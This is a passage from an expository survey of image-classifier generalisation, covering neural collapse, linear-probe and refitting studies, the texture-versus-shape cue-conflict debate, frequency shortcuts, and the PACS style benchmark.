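Much of the theory leaves out the images. *Neural Collapse Beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* (2025) describes a popular framework that treats the feature vectors as free variables, which the optimiser can set to any value. If the framework also penalises the size of the features, collapse is the optimal arrangement. The clusters form even though the model contains no cues, spurious or genuine, which seems to be the clearest support for the by-product claim. The same paper also analyses a model that includes the data, a two-layer network followed by a linear final layer, and gives conditions under which training produces both variability collapse and vanishing test error.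 *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (2025) extends the optimality result to the kinds of network used in practice.

Real networks do not always collapse fully. In *Quantifying the Variability Collapse of Neural Networks*, Xu and Liu (2023) prove that if feature size is not penalised and there are more features than classes, the features of a class can be arbitrarily spread out without increasing the training loss, provided the spread lies in directions that do not affect the final layer's output. In a ResNet-50, a mid-sized convolutional network, trained on ImageNet, they found that within-class spread fell steadily along the directions that separate the class means but kept growing in the remaining directions. Information about sketches could survive in these remaining directions, which are like the second coordinate in the example. The training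 method also matters, according to *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* (2026).

Papyan and colleagues regard neural collapse as beneficial. For 21 combinations of network and dataset, they compared test accuracy when training error reached zero with test accuracy at the end of training. Accuracy rose in 18 combinations, and the median change across all 21 was 0.35 percentage points. It fell in the other three, including two of the three networks trained on ImageNet, one of which fell from 65.04% to 62.38%. This is weak evidence that tight clusters help, because longer training changes more than tightness. The test images were also all of the same kind as the training images. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the view that tight clusters are a general sign of a bad classifier.

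### Collapse on new images and new classes

Hui and colleagues point out that neural collapse, as Papyan and colleagues measured it, is a fact about training images, and that its relevance to generalisation depends on what happens to other images. They therefore distinguish training collapse from two kinds of test collapse. All three are limits as training continues forever on a training set of fixed size:

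- In training collapse, every training image of a class ends up at the same point.
- In weak test collapse, every new image ends up at one of $K$ points, though it may be the wrong one.
- In strong test collapse, every new image ends up at the point of its correct class (more precisely, its most probable class).

Strong test collapse is practically impossible because it would have to hold for training sets of any size. Even a network trained on ten images would have to classify every new image perfectly. Weak test collapse is possible in principle but is not very useful on its own, because a network could map new images to the $K$ points at random.

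Hui and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 for 80,000 steps on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The ratio fell towards zero for the training images, but for the test images it levelled off well above zero under both the weak and the strong definition. They repeated the comparison with other networks on five datasets, and no test set collapsed. In a few cases, such as VGG networks on CIFAR-10, even the training images kept a noticeable spread.

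Hui and colleagues also varied the size of the training set from 12,500 to 50,000 images. With more data, the test clusters became tighter and the training clusters became looser. The networks with the tightest training clusters therefore generalised worst. A smaller training set is both easier to fit and less informative, so this result does not mean that tightness made them worse. They add that with unlimited training, the training ratio should go to zero for every dataset size.

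#### Relabelled photographs

In a separate experiment, Hui and colleagues tested whether collapsed features are useful for another task. They merged eight CIFAR-10 classes into two, objects (aeroplane, automobile, ship and truck) and animals (bird, cat, frog and horse). They trained a ResNet-18 on this two-class task with 20,000 images and saved copies of the network during training. They then trained each copy on the original eight classes, using 10,000 other images. The more collapsed the copy was, the lower its final accuracy on the eight classes. The same happened with a small network trained first to tell odd from even handwritten digits and then to identify each digit.

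If all animals have the same feature vector, a classifier can't use it to tell a cat from a frog. Hui and colleagues calculate that if the images in a balanced ten-class problem had only two distinct feature vectors, each shared by five classes, no classifier using those features could exceed 20% accuracy.

However, they retrained the whole network on the eight classes, so the experiment shows that collapsed copies are worse starting points but does not directly measure what information their features hold. Copies saved later also differ from earlier ones in more than how tightly their features cluster. The second task used the same sort of photographs as the first, with finer labels.

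#### Results in favour of collapse

Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, reach a more favourable conclusion. They measure tightness for a pair of classes at a time. Let $\mathrm{Var}_1$ and $\mathrm{Var}_2$ be the average squared distances of the images in each class from their class mean. The pairwise ratio is

$$V = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_1+\mathrm{Var}_2}{2\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2}$$

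They prove that, with high probability, the ratio for new images of the same two classes satisfies

$$V_{\text{new}} \le (V_{\text{train}} + B)(1+A)^2$$

where $A$ reflects the error in estimating the class means from a limited number of images, and $B$ also reflects the error in estimating the spread. Both shrink roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$ for $m$ training images per class, if the class means stay well apart. *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) obtains the same rate for the gap between the spread of training images and the spread in the whole population.

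This is compatible with the failure of test collapse. In the example, the pairwise ratio is 0.00125. If $A$ were 0.1 and $B$ were 0.01, the bound for new photographs would be about 0.014, roughly eleven times that ratio. Longer training could reduce $V_{\text{train}}$ to zero, but the bound would still be about 0.012, and only more data would reduce it further. Hui and colleagues fix the amount of data and extend the training, while the result of Galanti and colleagues is useful when there is a lot of data.

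Galanti and colleagues also argue that collapse carries over to new classes, which would explain why a few labelled images are often enough to teach a pretrained network a new category. Their follow-up, *Generalization Bounds for Few-Shot Transfer Learning with Pretrained Classifiers* (Galanti, György and Hutter, 2022), notes that the earlier analysis relied on assumptions that may be hard to justify in practice. It proves a weaker result, which bounds the error of a classifier that assigns each image to the nearest class mean, and notes that these bounds are typically loose. The results in both papers require training on many classes with many images each. Hui and colleagues trained their network on two classes, which a single direction can separate. An encoder that separates hundreds of classes must make many more distinctions, some of which will probably also be useful for a class it has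 never seen. This may be why the two groups reach opposite conclusions about transfer.

Neither result covers an unseen style. The proof for new images assumes that they come from the same distribution as the training images of their class. The follow-up on new classes assumes that old and new classes are independent draws from one distribution over classes. If the training classes were photographs of various animals, a class of zebra photographs might count as another draw, but a class of dog sketches would not, because the process that produced the training classes never produces sketches. The relabelling experiment does not cover unseen styles either, since it changed the labels but kept the photographs.

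### Whether the information is lost or misread

In the example, the same 50% accuracy on sketches could mean that the encoder had discarded the difference between a dog and an elephant, or that the final layer was using the wrong coordinate. To tell these apart, researchers freeze the encoder and fit a new linear classifier, called a linear probe, on its features. If the images used to fit the probe include labelled ones in the test style, a high score means that the features contain the information, but not that anyone could have found it from the training styles alone.

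In *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022) included images in the test style when refitting a classifier's final layer. On each of four benchmarks, including the seven-class set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, they adapted a pretrained ResNet-50 by ERM to all the training styles (or other kinds of domain), froze the encoder, and fitted a new final layer on images from every style. They call this "cheating", although none of the test images were used for fitting. The refitted classifiers beat the best methods of the time by about 10 to 15 percentage points. They usually came close to networks trained end to end on all the styles, though the gap was about 5 points in a few cases.

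Rosenfeld and colleagues tested whether a linear classifier could fit almost anything given thousands of features by refitting it on the pretrained encoder before its adaptation to the training styles. This did not ensure good accuracy, so the adaptation had made the features more useful for the held-out style, even though the original final layer did not use them well.

Refitting helped much less without images from the test style. Rosenfeld and colleagues proposed rescaling the features of each training style to a common mean and covariance, then fitting one final layer to all of them. Accuracy rose from 84.3% to 85.6% on unseen paintings. On unseen sketches it rose from 74.9% to 76.7%, which is within the uncertainty of the measurements. The features contained much of the information needed to classify the unseen styles, but the training styles gave little indication of how to extract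 it.

#### Refitting after a shortcut

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, ran similar tests on networks with a known shortcut. They trained one network on the land-bird and water-bird task that Hermann and colleagues also used, but with backgrounds that always matched the bird. Its accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background was 38.4%. When the researchers replaced the background with plain grey, it reached 94%, so it had learned to recognise the birds but misleading backgrounds had caused it to misclassify them. With the standard version of the data, in which 95% of backgrounds match, refitting the final layer on a small balanced set raised accuracy on the worst-performing combination from 74.9% to 92.9%.

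These networks were pretrained on ImageNet and may have learned about birds there. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on stacked images like those of Shah and colleagues, with a digit above a second picture. When the digit matched the label in every training image, worst-group accuracy was 0%. A linear probe fitted on balanced data could still recover the second picture's class with high accuracy if that picture was another digit or an item of clothing, but it did much less well if the picture was a photograph of a car or truck. When the shortcut was perfectly reliable and the alternative was much more complex, the encoder seemed to lack information about the second picture's class, or at least to lack it in a form that a linear classifier could use.

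A training set of photographs alone may be closer to this unfavourable case than to the others, because it contains few examples that contradict a style-bound cue. Kirichenko and colleagues refitted the final layer of a ResNet-50 on the original ImageNet photographs plus stylised copies, in which an algorithm had replaced the textures. Accuracy on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, paintings and other renditions of ImageNet classes, rose from 23.8% to 27.2%. Training the whole network on the same mixture gave 27.6%, so refitting achieved nearly all of the small benefit of retraining. The refit used no images from ImageNet-R, which may explain why the gain was so much smaller than in the experiments of Rosenfeld and colleagues, although the datasets also differ in other ways.

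#### Probing earlier layers

A network computes its feature vector layer by layer, and each layer can use only what the earlier ones pass on. If a probe on an earlier layer does better than a probe on the last one, the later layers have removed information or made it harder to read. Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, used this comparison to challenge the idea that refitting the final layer is enough. They fitted probes on every layer of frozen networks and chose the best layer using a held-out set from the test distribution.

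One set of tests used probes fitted on images from the test distribution. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted photographs, the best earlier layer reached 75.3% accuracy and the last layer 69.9%. The earlier layer has eight times as many features, but most of the gap remained when both were reduced to 512 dimensions (74.6% and 69.9%). Nonlinear probes did not close it either. This is good evidence that the later layers lose usable information about corrupted photographs, at least in this network. Vision transformers showed smaller differences, and on one dataset the last layer was slightly better.

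In the other set of tests, Uselis and Oh fitted the probes only on training data. For predicting hair colour in photographs of faces, where gender is a shortcut, worst-group accuracy rose from 56.0% with the last layer to 82.0% with the best earlier layer. The gains were much smaller when the style changed, at about 2 percentage points on silhouettes and on images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, and 0.34 points on ImageNet-R. Switching to an earlier layer therefore helps little when the style changes. The small gains do not measure how much information about drawings each layer contains, because the probes in the style tests were trained only on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

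#### Training on a single domain

Two recent papers argue that training on a single domain makes the loss of information especially severe. Both study OOD detection, which means recognising that an image does not belong to the training distribution. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) reports an unusually large reduction in the number of dimensions that the features effectively use. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, the best features contain no information about the domain.

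The theorem assumes a loss that penalises the encoder for keeping information about the image that does not help to predict the label, and ordinary ERM has no such term. It also assumes that the domain features are unrelated to the label in training, which excludes shortcuts because they predict the label. Losing information about style would not necessarily hurt a classifier. An encoder that gave a sketched dog the same vector as a photographed dog could not be used to detect that the style was new, but the sketch would still be classified correctly. It therefore matters which information tight features discard. There is fairly strong evidence that they lose finer distinctions within a class, but the refitting experiments suggest that they often keep a good part of the cues that identify a drawn dog.

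### Whether tightness causes the failure

A construction by Hui and colleagues rules out the simplest version of the causal claim. Take any trained classifier and add layers that replace its feature vector with a code for the predicted class, such as $(1, 0)$ for a dog and $(0, 1)$ for an elephant. The new network gives the same answer as the old one for every image, whatever its style. If the old network classified all its training images correctly, the new one has a training ratio of exactly zero. They use this construction to show that weak test collapse is possible, but it applies equally to sketches, so if the original network classified sketches well, the perfectly collapsed one does too.

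Clusters can also become looser without changing any predictions. If we multiply the second coordinate in the example by 10, the within-class spread of the photographs rises from 0.08 to 4.04 and the ratio rises from 0.005 to about 0.25, but every prediction stays the same because the final layer never used that coordinate. Xu and Liu criticise the ratio because it changes under linear transformations of the features that a new linear classifier could undo. They propose an index that does not change under these transformations, and in the example it is about 0.0025 both before and after the multiplication. However, this index is also measured on training images, so it contains no information about where the sketches are.

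A more plausible version of the claim is that, during training, the pressure to give all images of a class the same vector might lead the encoder to drop cues it would otherwise have kept, including some that an unseen style would require. The relabelling experiment and some comparisons between layers fit this account. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, measured collapse at various layers of a convolutional network trained on 100 ImageNet classes. More collapsed layers were better at OOD detection (correlation 0.77) and worse at what the paper calls OOD generalisation (correlation $-0.60$). But layers differ in many ways besides tightness, and the paper measures OOD generalisation as accuracy on new classes, using a probe fitted on labelled images of those classes.

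Harun and colleagues went further and changed the tightness directly. They added a penalty to the training loss that pushes each feature vector away from its nearest neighbour. For a batch of $N$ images whose feature vectors $\bar z_n$ have length 1, it is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log\left(\min_{i\neq n}\lVert \bar z_n-\bar z_i\rVert\right)$$

The penalty grows without limit as two vectors approach each other, so a class cannot shrink to a point. It applies to the encoder. An extra block between the encoder and the final layer then collapses the features for the original classification task. The looser encoder features transferred better to new classes. Xu and Liu cite a related result by Kornblith and colleagues, in which a change to the loss that reduced the separation between classes also improved transfer.

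By contrast, Galanti and colleagues report in their follow-up that Goldblum and colleagues improved accuracy on new classes with few labelled examples by modifying training to encourage tighter clusters. Both interventions may also have changed which cues the encoders learned, in which case neither isolates the effect of tightness. It is also possible that tight clusters help when only a few labelled images are available, because a few are then enough to locate the class mean, and that looser features help when there are enough images to fit a full probe.

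These interventions measured accuracy on new classes after fitting a new classifier, whereas with an unseen style the classes stay the same and the final layer has been trained only on the training styles. The closest evidence comes from Uselis and Oh, who measured the pairwise ratio at each layer of a ResNet-18 on corrupted CIFAR photographs. The last layer before the classifier was the most collapsed, and probes on it were less accurate than probes on earlier, looser layers. This fits the causal claim for corrupted photographs, although earlier layers are also less specialised in other respects. On ImageNet-R, probes on earlier layers gained only 0.34 points on average. The gain should have been considerably larger if tightness in the last layer were also the main obstacle to recognising drawings and paintings.

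## Laboratory tests of which visual cues classifiers use

To find out which visual cues a classifier uses, researchers make images in which two cues conflict or one is missing, and measure how its answers change. These tests are needed because neither the classifier's accuracy on sketches nor the tightness of its feature clusters shows which cue it uses. The best-known experiment of this kind made reliance on texture the leading suspected cause of failures on drawings. Later work has criticised the experiment's design, and some of the criticisms are serious.

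### The cue-conflict experiment

Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested four convolutional networks (CNNs) trained on ImageNet. They made greyscale, silhouette and outline copies of 160 photographs of objects on a white background, ten for each of 16 everyday categories such as cat, car and clock. The networks recognised the greyscale copies about as well as people did. They did much worse than people on silhouettes, and the gap was even larger on outlines.

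This could be because the networks needed the missing texture, or because silhouettes look unlike anything in ImageNet and networks tend to perform badly on such unfamiliar images. Geirhos and colleagues therefore wanted images that were statistically closer to photographs but combined the shape of one category with the texture of another.

They made these images with style transfer, an algorithm that adjusts an image until a network's internal features match the content of one picture and the texture statistics of another. The textures came from another 48 photographs. For animals, these showed patches of skin or fur, and for man-made objects they often showed many copies of the object side by side, such as a wall of bottles. One of the 1,280 resulting images shows a cat with elephant skin. All four networks had classified every source photograph correctly, so a network that classified this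 image as an elephant had recognised the cat in the original photograph.

Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern that limited further visual processing. Participants then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 category icons. The experimenters told them there was no right or wrong answer. Across nine experiments, 97 people completed 48,560 trials.

The usual summary of the results is the shape bias,

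$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}}+N_{\text{texture}}}$$

where $N_{\text{shape}}$ counts the answers that match the shape and $N_{\text{texture}}$ those that match the texture. Answers that match neither do not count. People had a shape bias of 95.9%. The figure was 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

### Training on Stylized-ImageNet

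Geirhos and colleagues then tested whether different training data would change this preference. They repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. In the resulting dataset, Stylized-ImageNet, the outlines mostly survive but local texture no longer predicts the class. A ResNet-50 trained on it had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% for the same architecture trained on photographs. The training and test images came from different style-transfer algorithms, which makes it less likely that the network had merely got used to one algorithm's artefacts.

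Training on stylised images also carried over to photographs much better than training on photographs carried over to stylised images. Top-5 accuracy counts an answer as correct if the right class is among the five highest-scoring classes. By this measure, the network trained on photographs reached 92.9% on photographs and 16.4% on stylised images. The network trained on stylised images reached 79.0% on stylised images and 82.6% on photographs.

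A third comparison used networks that process only small patches of an image and cannot relate distant parts. With patches of 9 by 9 pixels, such a network reached 70.0% on ImageNet but only 10.0% on Stylized-ImageNet. A network can therefore classify much of ImageNet from local detail, largely without learning whole outlines.

This is good evidence that the training data determine which cue a network relies on, since the design and the labels stayed the same. The stylised network also performed better under almost every image distortion tested, apart from blur. It is less clear that using shape caused this improvement, because repainting also made the training images far more varied.

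### Data augmentation and unused shape information

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2020) examined the source of the preference for texture in more detail in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*. They first trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on pictures of a large letter made up of small copies of another letter. Both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, so their design does not prevent them from learning shape.

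Texture bias is partly caused by data augmentation, which makes random changes to training images. Standard training shows the network a random crop that may cover as little as 8% of the photograph. Such a crop of an elephant will usually contain skin but often only a fragment of the outline. Using central crops instead raised the shape bias of a ResNet-50 from 19.5% to 28.4%. With larger random crops, colour distortion, blur, noise and longer training, shape bias reached 62.2% without any stylised images. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 76.6% to 71.1%.

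The network's design mattered less. Replacing convolution with a form of local attention, the operation transformers rely on, lowered the shape bias only from 23.2% to 20.2%.

Hermann and colleagues also fitted linear probes on frozen networks to test whether the networks contained unused shape information. A probe on AlexNet's last convolutional layer identified the shape category of cue-conflict images with 77.9% accuracy and the texture category with 65.6%. Guessing would give 6.25%. In ResNet-50, the figures were 66.2% for shape and 80.9% for texture. Both networks still mostly classified the images by texture. Shape became harder to recover in later layers, so the networks lost some of the shape information before the output and left some of the rest unused. This agrees with the refitting experiments on birds and backgrounds, in which the encoder contained information that the original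 final layer did not use.

### The challenge from feature suppression

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the original conclusion. They find three faults in the cue-conflict experiment:

- The texture cue contains more than texture. It brings along the colours of the source photograph and pieces of its shapes, such as parts of chairs in a "chair texture".
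- Style transfer fills the background with texture as well as the object. Convolutional networks add up evidence from all over the image, so the texture category gets more of it.
- People answered by clicking on icons that showed the silhouettes of the categories. This may have steered them towards shape when they were unsure.

The two-cue example shows why the second fault could matter. In a classifier with weights of 0.1 on texture and 0.7 on shape, texture contributes 0.3 to the margin on a photograph and shape contributes 0.7. If the two cues conflict at their usual strengths, the classifier follows shape. If a textured background triples the texture reading, the same classifier follows texture, by 0.9 to 0.7.

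Burgert and colleagues used suppression instead of cue conflict, weakening one cue and measuring how much accuracy remained. They used 50 ImageNet photographs for each of 16 categories. To disrupt global shape, they cut each photograph into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6 by 6 grid also broke up local shape, such as the contours of individual parts. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the photographs to greyscale.

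Twenty people took the same test as the networks. Each saw only one version of any photograph and chose a name from an alphabetical list, instead of an icon, or answered "not clear". The table gives accuracy on the altered images as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
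| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| Vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| Vision transformer trained with CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The standard ResNet-50 kept about 80% of its accuracy when texture was reduced but only 28% when local shape was disrupted. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the model depends mainly on local shape. With the newer training recipe, the same architecture kept 62% when local shape was disrupted, so the weakness does not come from convolution alone. However, EfficientNet and MobileNetV3 kept only 24.0% and 21.7% on this test despite newer training.

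Networks trained on medical images depended more on colour, and those trained on satellite images depended more on texture. These results, like those of Hermann and colleagues, suggest that the training data strongly influence which cues a network uses.

### Preferring a cue and relying on it

The two experiments measure different things, so their results can both be right. The max-margin classifier from the two-cue example follows texture when texture contradicts shape, so its shape bias is 0%. But it still classifies correctly by shape when texture is missing, so it would lose no accuracy in a suppression test.

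This classifier prefers texture but does not rely on it. The new style determines which property matters. A pencil sketch has little of a photograph's texture, so reliance matters more. An oil painting may replace fur with brushwork that resembles another class, in which case preference also matters.

The main objection that a defender of cue conflict could raise against Burgert and colleagues is that they suppressed shape much more than texture. By their own measurements, the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture signal, while shuffling a 6 by 6 grid left only about 18% of the shape signal. The comparison between 80% and 28% is therefore between a partial removal of texture and a nearly complete removal of shape. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that suppression only reduces a cue. They also note that shuffling adds block-like artefacts, and that some newer training recipes use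 similar alterations, which may account for part of the improvement from 28% to 62%.

The two groups also define their terms differently. Geirhos and colleagues call any region whose statistics are the same throughout a texture, including a wall of bottles, even though each bottle has a shape. Burgert and colleagues count the contours of small parts as local shape. Some of what the first group calls texture is therefore shape for the second, and both sets of results are consistent with a network that relies more on small details than on the whole outline.

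The objection about icons affects only the results for human participants, so it cannot explain why the networks classified images by texture. The objection about backgrounds is stronger, but it applies equally to the network trained on Stylized-ImageNet, which classified the same images by shape 81% of the time. The suppression test shows that these networks can still classify some images without full texture, but not that they would rely on shape when shape and texture conflict.

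### Newer measures and newer models

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found further problems with the images themselves. They asked 88 people to identify the shape or texture category in a sample of the images. Agreement was 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If people cannot agree on which category the texture shows, it is hard to tell which cue a network is using when it picks a different category.

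They also criticise the shape bias as a measure. A model that recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures has the same shape bias as one that recognises 80% and 20%. An increase can therefore mean that a network has become worse at texture and no better at shape. The ratio also leaves out answers that match neither the shape nor the texture. The baseline ResNet-50 of Hermann and colleagues gave the shape category for 11.7% of images and the texture category for 48.4%, so its shape bias of 19.5% excludes the other 40% of images. The averaging method also varies. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025), for example, reports the median across categories.

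Kim and colleagues built a replacement test with separate images for shape and texture. It has ten categories that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglass, and ten mainly by texture, such as strawberry. For each image, a network scores 1 if it ranks the right class first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third and so on. The standard ResNet-50 showed almost no preference for either cue on this test, with a texture share of 0.49 compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. But each category has one unusually distinctive cue, so the result may not hold for categories such as dogs and horses.

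Most of these figures describe networks trained on ImageNet alone. Models trained on web images and text rely more on shape. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) ran the original cue-conflict test on vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. Shape bias ranged from 52.9% to 73.8% on multiple-choice questions, compared with about 60% for a large CLIP model and 96% for people. One model's shape bias varied between 49% and 72% depending on how the question was worded. The only models they knew of with a shape bias at the human level were classifiers built from image generators. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) also reports that generative models rely much more on shape, though the results vary widely between objects.

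Other tests measure shape recognition without setting it against texture. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, 2025) used pairs of images that contain the same local pieces arranged to depict different objects, and a model has to recognise both. DINOv2, SigLIP2 and EVA-CLIP, which are transformers trained without class labels or on images with text, had some of the highest scores among 86 models. Kim and colleagues also found a shape preference in every DINOv2 and OpenCLIP model they tested, whereas the old cue-conflict images showed a clear preference in only one of three OpenCLIP models.

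*Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on current models. It tested the open-weight models Qwen3.5, Gemma 4 and InternVL3.5 on seven kinds of conflict between visual cues, but not shape against texture. One kind combined the coarse structure of one picture with the fine detail of another. People chose the picture supplying the coarse structure 79.5% of the time, compared with 60.4% for InternVL3.5-8B, 55.8% for Qwen3.5-9B and 44.1% for Gemma-4-12B. These models thus still give fine detail more weight than people do, although the human preference also depends on how large the picture appears. Explicitly asking the models for the coarse picture raised their rates only to between 56% and 68%.

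Current models seem to use shape much more than the networks of 2018 did, but less consistently than people do. Their training data probably include many drawings, so these scores cannot show how the models would classify images in a style they had never seen.

### Frequency shortcuts

Researchers can also describe an image as a sum of waves, rather than through human-chosen categories such as shape and texture. Low frequencies carry broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies carry fine detail. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, define a frequency shortcut as a set of frequencies that a network uses to recognise a particular class.

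To find which frequencies a network uses to recognise a class, researchers removed one frequency at a time from images of that class and recorded how much the loss increased. They then kept the 5% of frequencies whose removal increased the loss most and deleted the rest from all test images, including those of other classes. If the network still recognises the class, these frequencies are sufficient for recognising it. If the network also assigns many images of other classes to this class, it is responding to the frequencies and not to the object.

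A ResNet-18 trained on ten ImageNet classes still recognised 80% of zebras in this test, but it also labelled 12% of the other images "zebra", up from 0.2% on the unfiltered images. The network also classified a photograph of zebra-patterned clothing as a zebra with 99.8% confidence.

Training on stylised images removed the zebra shortcut but created a new one. When images were filtered to keep only the frequencies most important for recognising Siamese cats, the network trained on stylised images recognised 98% of the cats but also labelled 55% of all other images "Siamese cat". Wang and colleagues describe this shortcut as based on shape. A network biased towards shape can therefore still learn shortcuts, since it may use only a crude part of the shape. *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* reports that most frequency shortcuts in networks trained on all of ImageNet correspond to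 texture.

Wang and colleagues also collected test images in seven styles, including cartoons, paintings, sketches and toys. They replaced each class with a related one, for example zebras with horses and container ships with fishing vessels. The ordinary ResNet-18 recognised 37% of the images on average. It recognised 3% of the horses and 43% of the fishing vessels. They argue that a network using a shortcut can seem to generalise when the new images happen to share the feature it relies on, as fishing vessels share some texture with container ships.

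That is plausible, but the evidence is mixed. A network that had learned to recognise zebras perfectly might not label a horse a zebra either. The stylised network scored even higher on fishing vessels, at 64%, although the method found no container-ship shortcut in it.

Classifiers can also use low frequencies, the coarse patterns in an image, as shortcuts. In June 2026, Şirin and colleagues studied this in texture images, including tissue samples, fabrics and types of ground, where the fine pattern defines the class. They removed the lowest frequencies from both training and test images and retrained the networks. Accuracy rose on ordinary test images, and by up to 40% on foggy ones. Fog mainly changes the low frequencies, on which the original networks depended. Blur mainly affects fine detail and had reduced those networks' accuracy only slightly.

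Şirin and colleagues also tested pretrained models on the images of ground. Removing low frequencies made DINOv2 slightly more accurate and CLIP much less accurate, but made no difference to the accuracy of the much larger DINOv3. Removing them also improved results on photographs of familiar objects against new backgrounds, by 4% and 8% in two tests. None of these tests changed the style from photograph to drawing, but they show that "texture" is too narrow a term for the cues networks rely on.

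### A peak in the middle of training

If a network learns general cues first and shortcuts later, its accuracy on unseen styles should rise and then fall during training. Fu, Dong and Meng (2025) report this pattern in *Disentangling Content from Style to Overcome Shortcut Learning*. They trained a masked autoencoder, which learns without labels by filling in hidden parts of an image, on photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, hiding three quarters of each image. Every 200 epochs (passes through the training data), they fitted a linear probe and tested it on ordinary photographs and on stylised copies.

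| Epochs | Ordinary photographs | Stylised copies |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 56.66% | 7.77% |
| 600 | 65.58% | 11.87% |
| 1,000 | 69.32% | 13.23% |
| 1,400 | 70.49% | 12.95% |
| 1,600 | 70.30% | 12.57% |

Accuracy on the stylised copies peaked at 1,000 epochs, while accuracy on ordinary photographs kept rising until 1,400. Fu and colleagues conclude that the network came to rely less on general structure and more on texture.

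A fall of 0.66 percentage points in what appears to be a single run is weak evidence for this conclusion. With the usual 50 test images per class, it amounts to 33 images out of 5,000. Part of the decline may simply come from training for too long. When the autoencoder was trained on stylised images instead, its accuracy on stylised test images peaked at 27.61% after 800 epochs and fell to 26.21% by the end, a larger drop without any change of style between training and testing.

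The experiment is also poor evidence about tight clusters. A masked autoencoder trains without class labels, so nothing in its loss pulls images of the same class together, and variability collapse probably did not cause the decline.

### From artificial images to real sketches

Cue-conflict and stylised images have an unusual style of their own. A cat's outline filled with elephant skin, for example, is unlike ordinary artwork, and a network may fail on it for reasons unrelated to drawings. A low score on stylised copies shows that a network cannot handle the output of a particular algorithm, but not whether it can handle sketches.

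Hermann and colleagues added their augmentations one after another and measured each network's shape bias and its accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, which contains human-drawn sketches of the ImageNet classes.

| Training of the ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Photographs | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 19.5% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
| + colour distortion | 25.8% | 76.9% | 28.1% |
| + blur | 30.7% | 76.8% | 29.0% |
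| + noise | 36.1% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
| + larger crops | 48.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
| + stronger augmentation | 55.2% | 72.0% | 30.4% |
| + longer training | 62.2% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

Colour distortion produced 5.7 of the 8.1 points gained on sketches but only a small part of the increase in shape bias. This makes sense if the network had relied on colour, which most sketches lack and which the shape bias does not measure. The last two steps raised the shape bias by 13.5 points without improving accuracy on sketches. Falling accuracy on photographs may have hidden some benefit, but accuracy on sketches clearly does not double when the shape bias does.

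Suppression tests are not a reliable substitute either. The standard ResNet-50 of Burgert and colleagues kept 80% of its accuracy when a filter reduced texture, while the baseline network in the table scored only 29% as high on sketches as on photographs. The first test used 16 categories and photographs that a ResNet-50 already classified with confidence, and the second used 1,000 classes. But the images also differ, because a smoothed photograph keeps its colours, shading and the edges that a camera records, whereas a sketch replaces them with pen strokes.

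## Benchmarks that hold out a whole style

Style benchmarks use pictures that people drew, painted or photographed, instead of images altered by an algorithm. Researchers sort the pictures by style, leave one style out of training and measure the classifier's accuracy on it. Researchers call this task domain generalisation.

### PACS

PACS, the seven-class collection that several earlier experiments used, is named after its four styles: photo, art painting, cartoon and sketch. It contains 9,991 images. According to *Fuse and Attend* (2022), 1,670 are photographs, 2,048 paintings, 2,344 cartoons and 3,929 sketches.

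A full test has four rounds. In each, researchers train a network on three styles and test it on the fourth. They usually report the average of the four accuracies. Li and colleagues, who designed the test, trained on 90% of the images in the three styles, used the other 10% to choose the best version of the network, and tested on every image in the fourth style.

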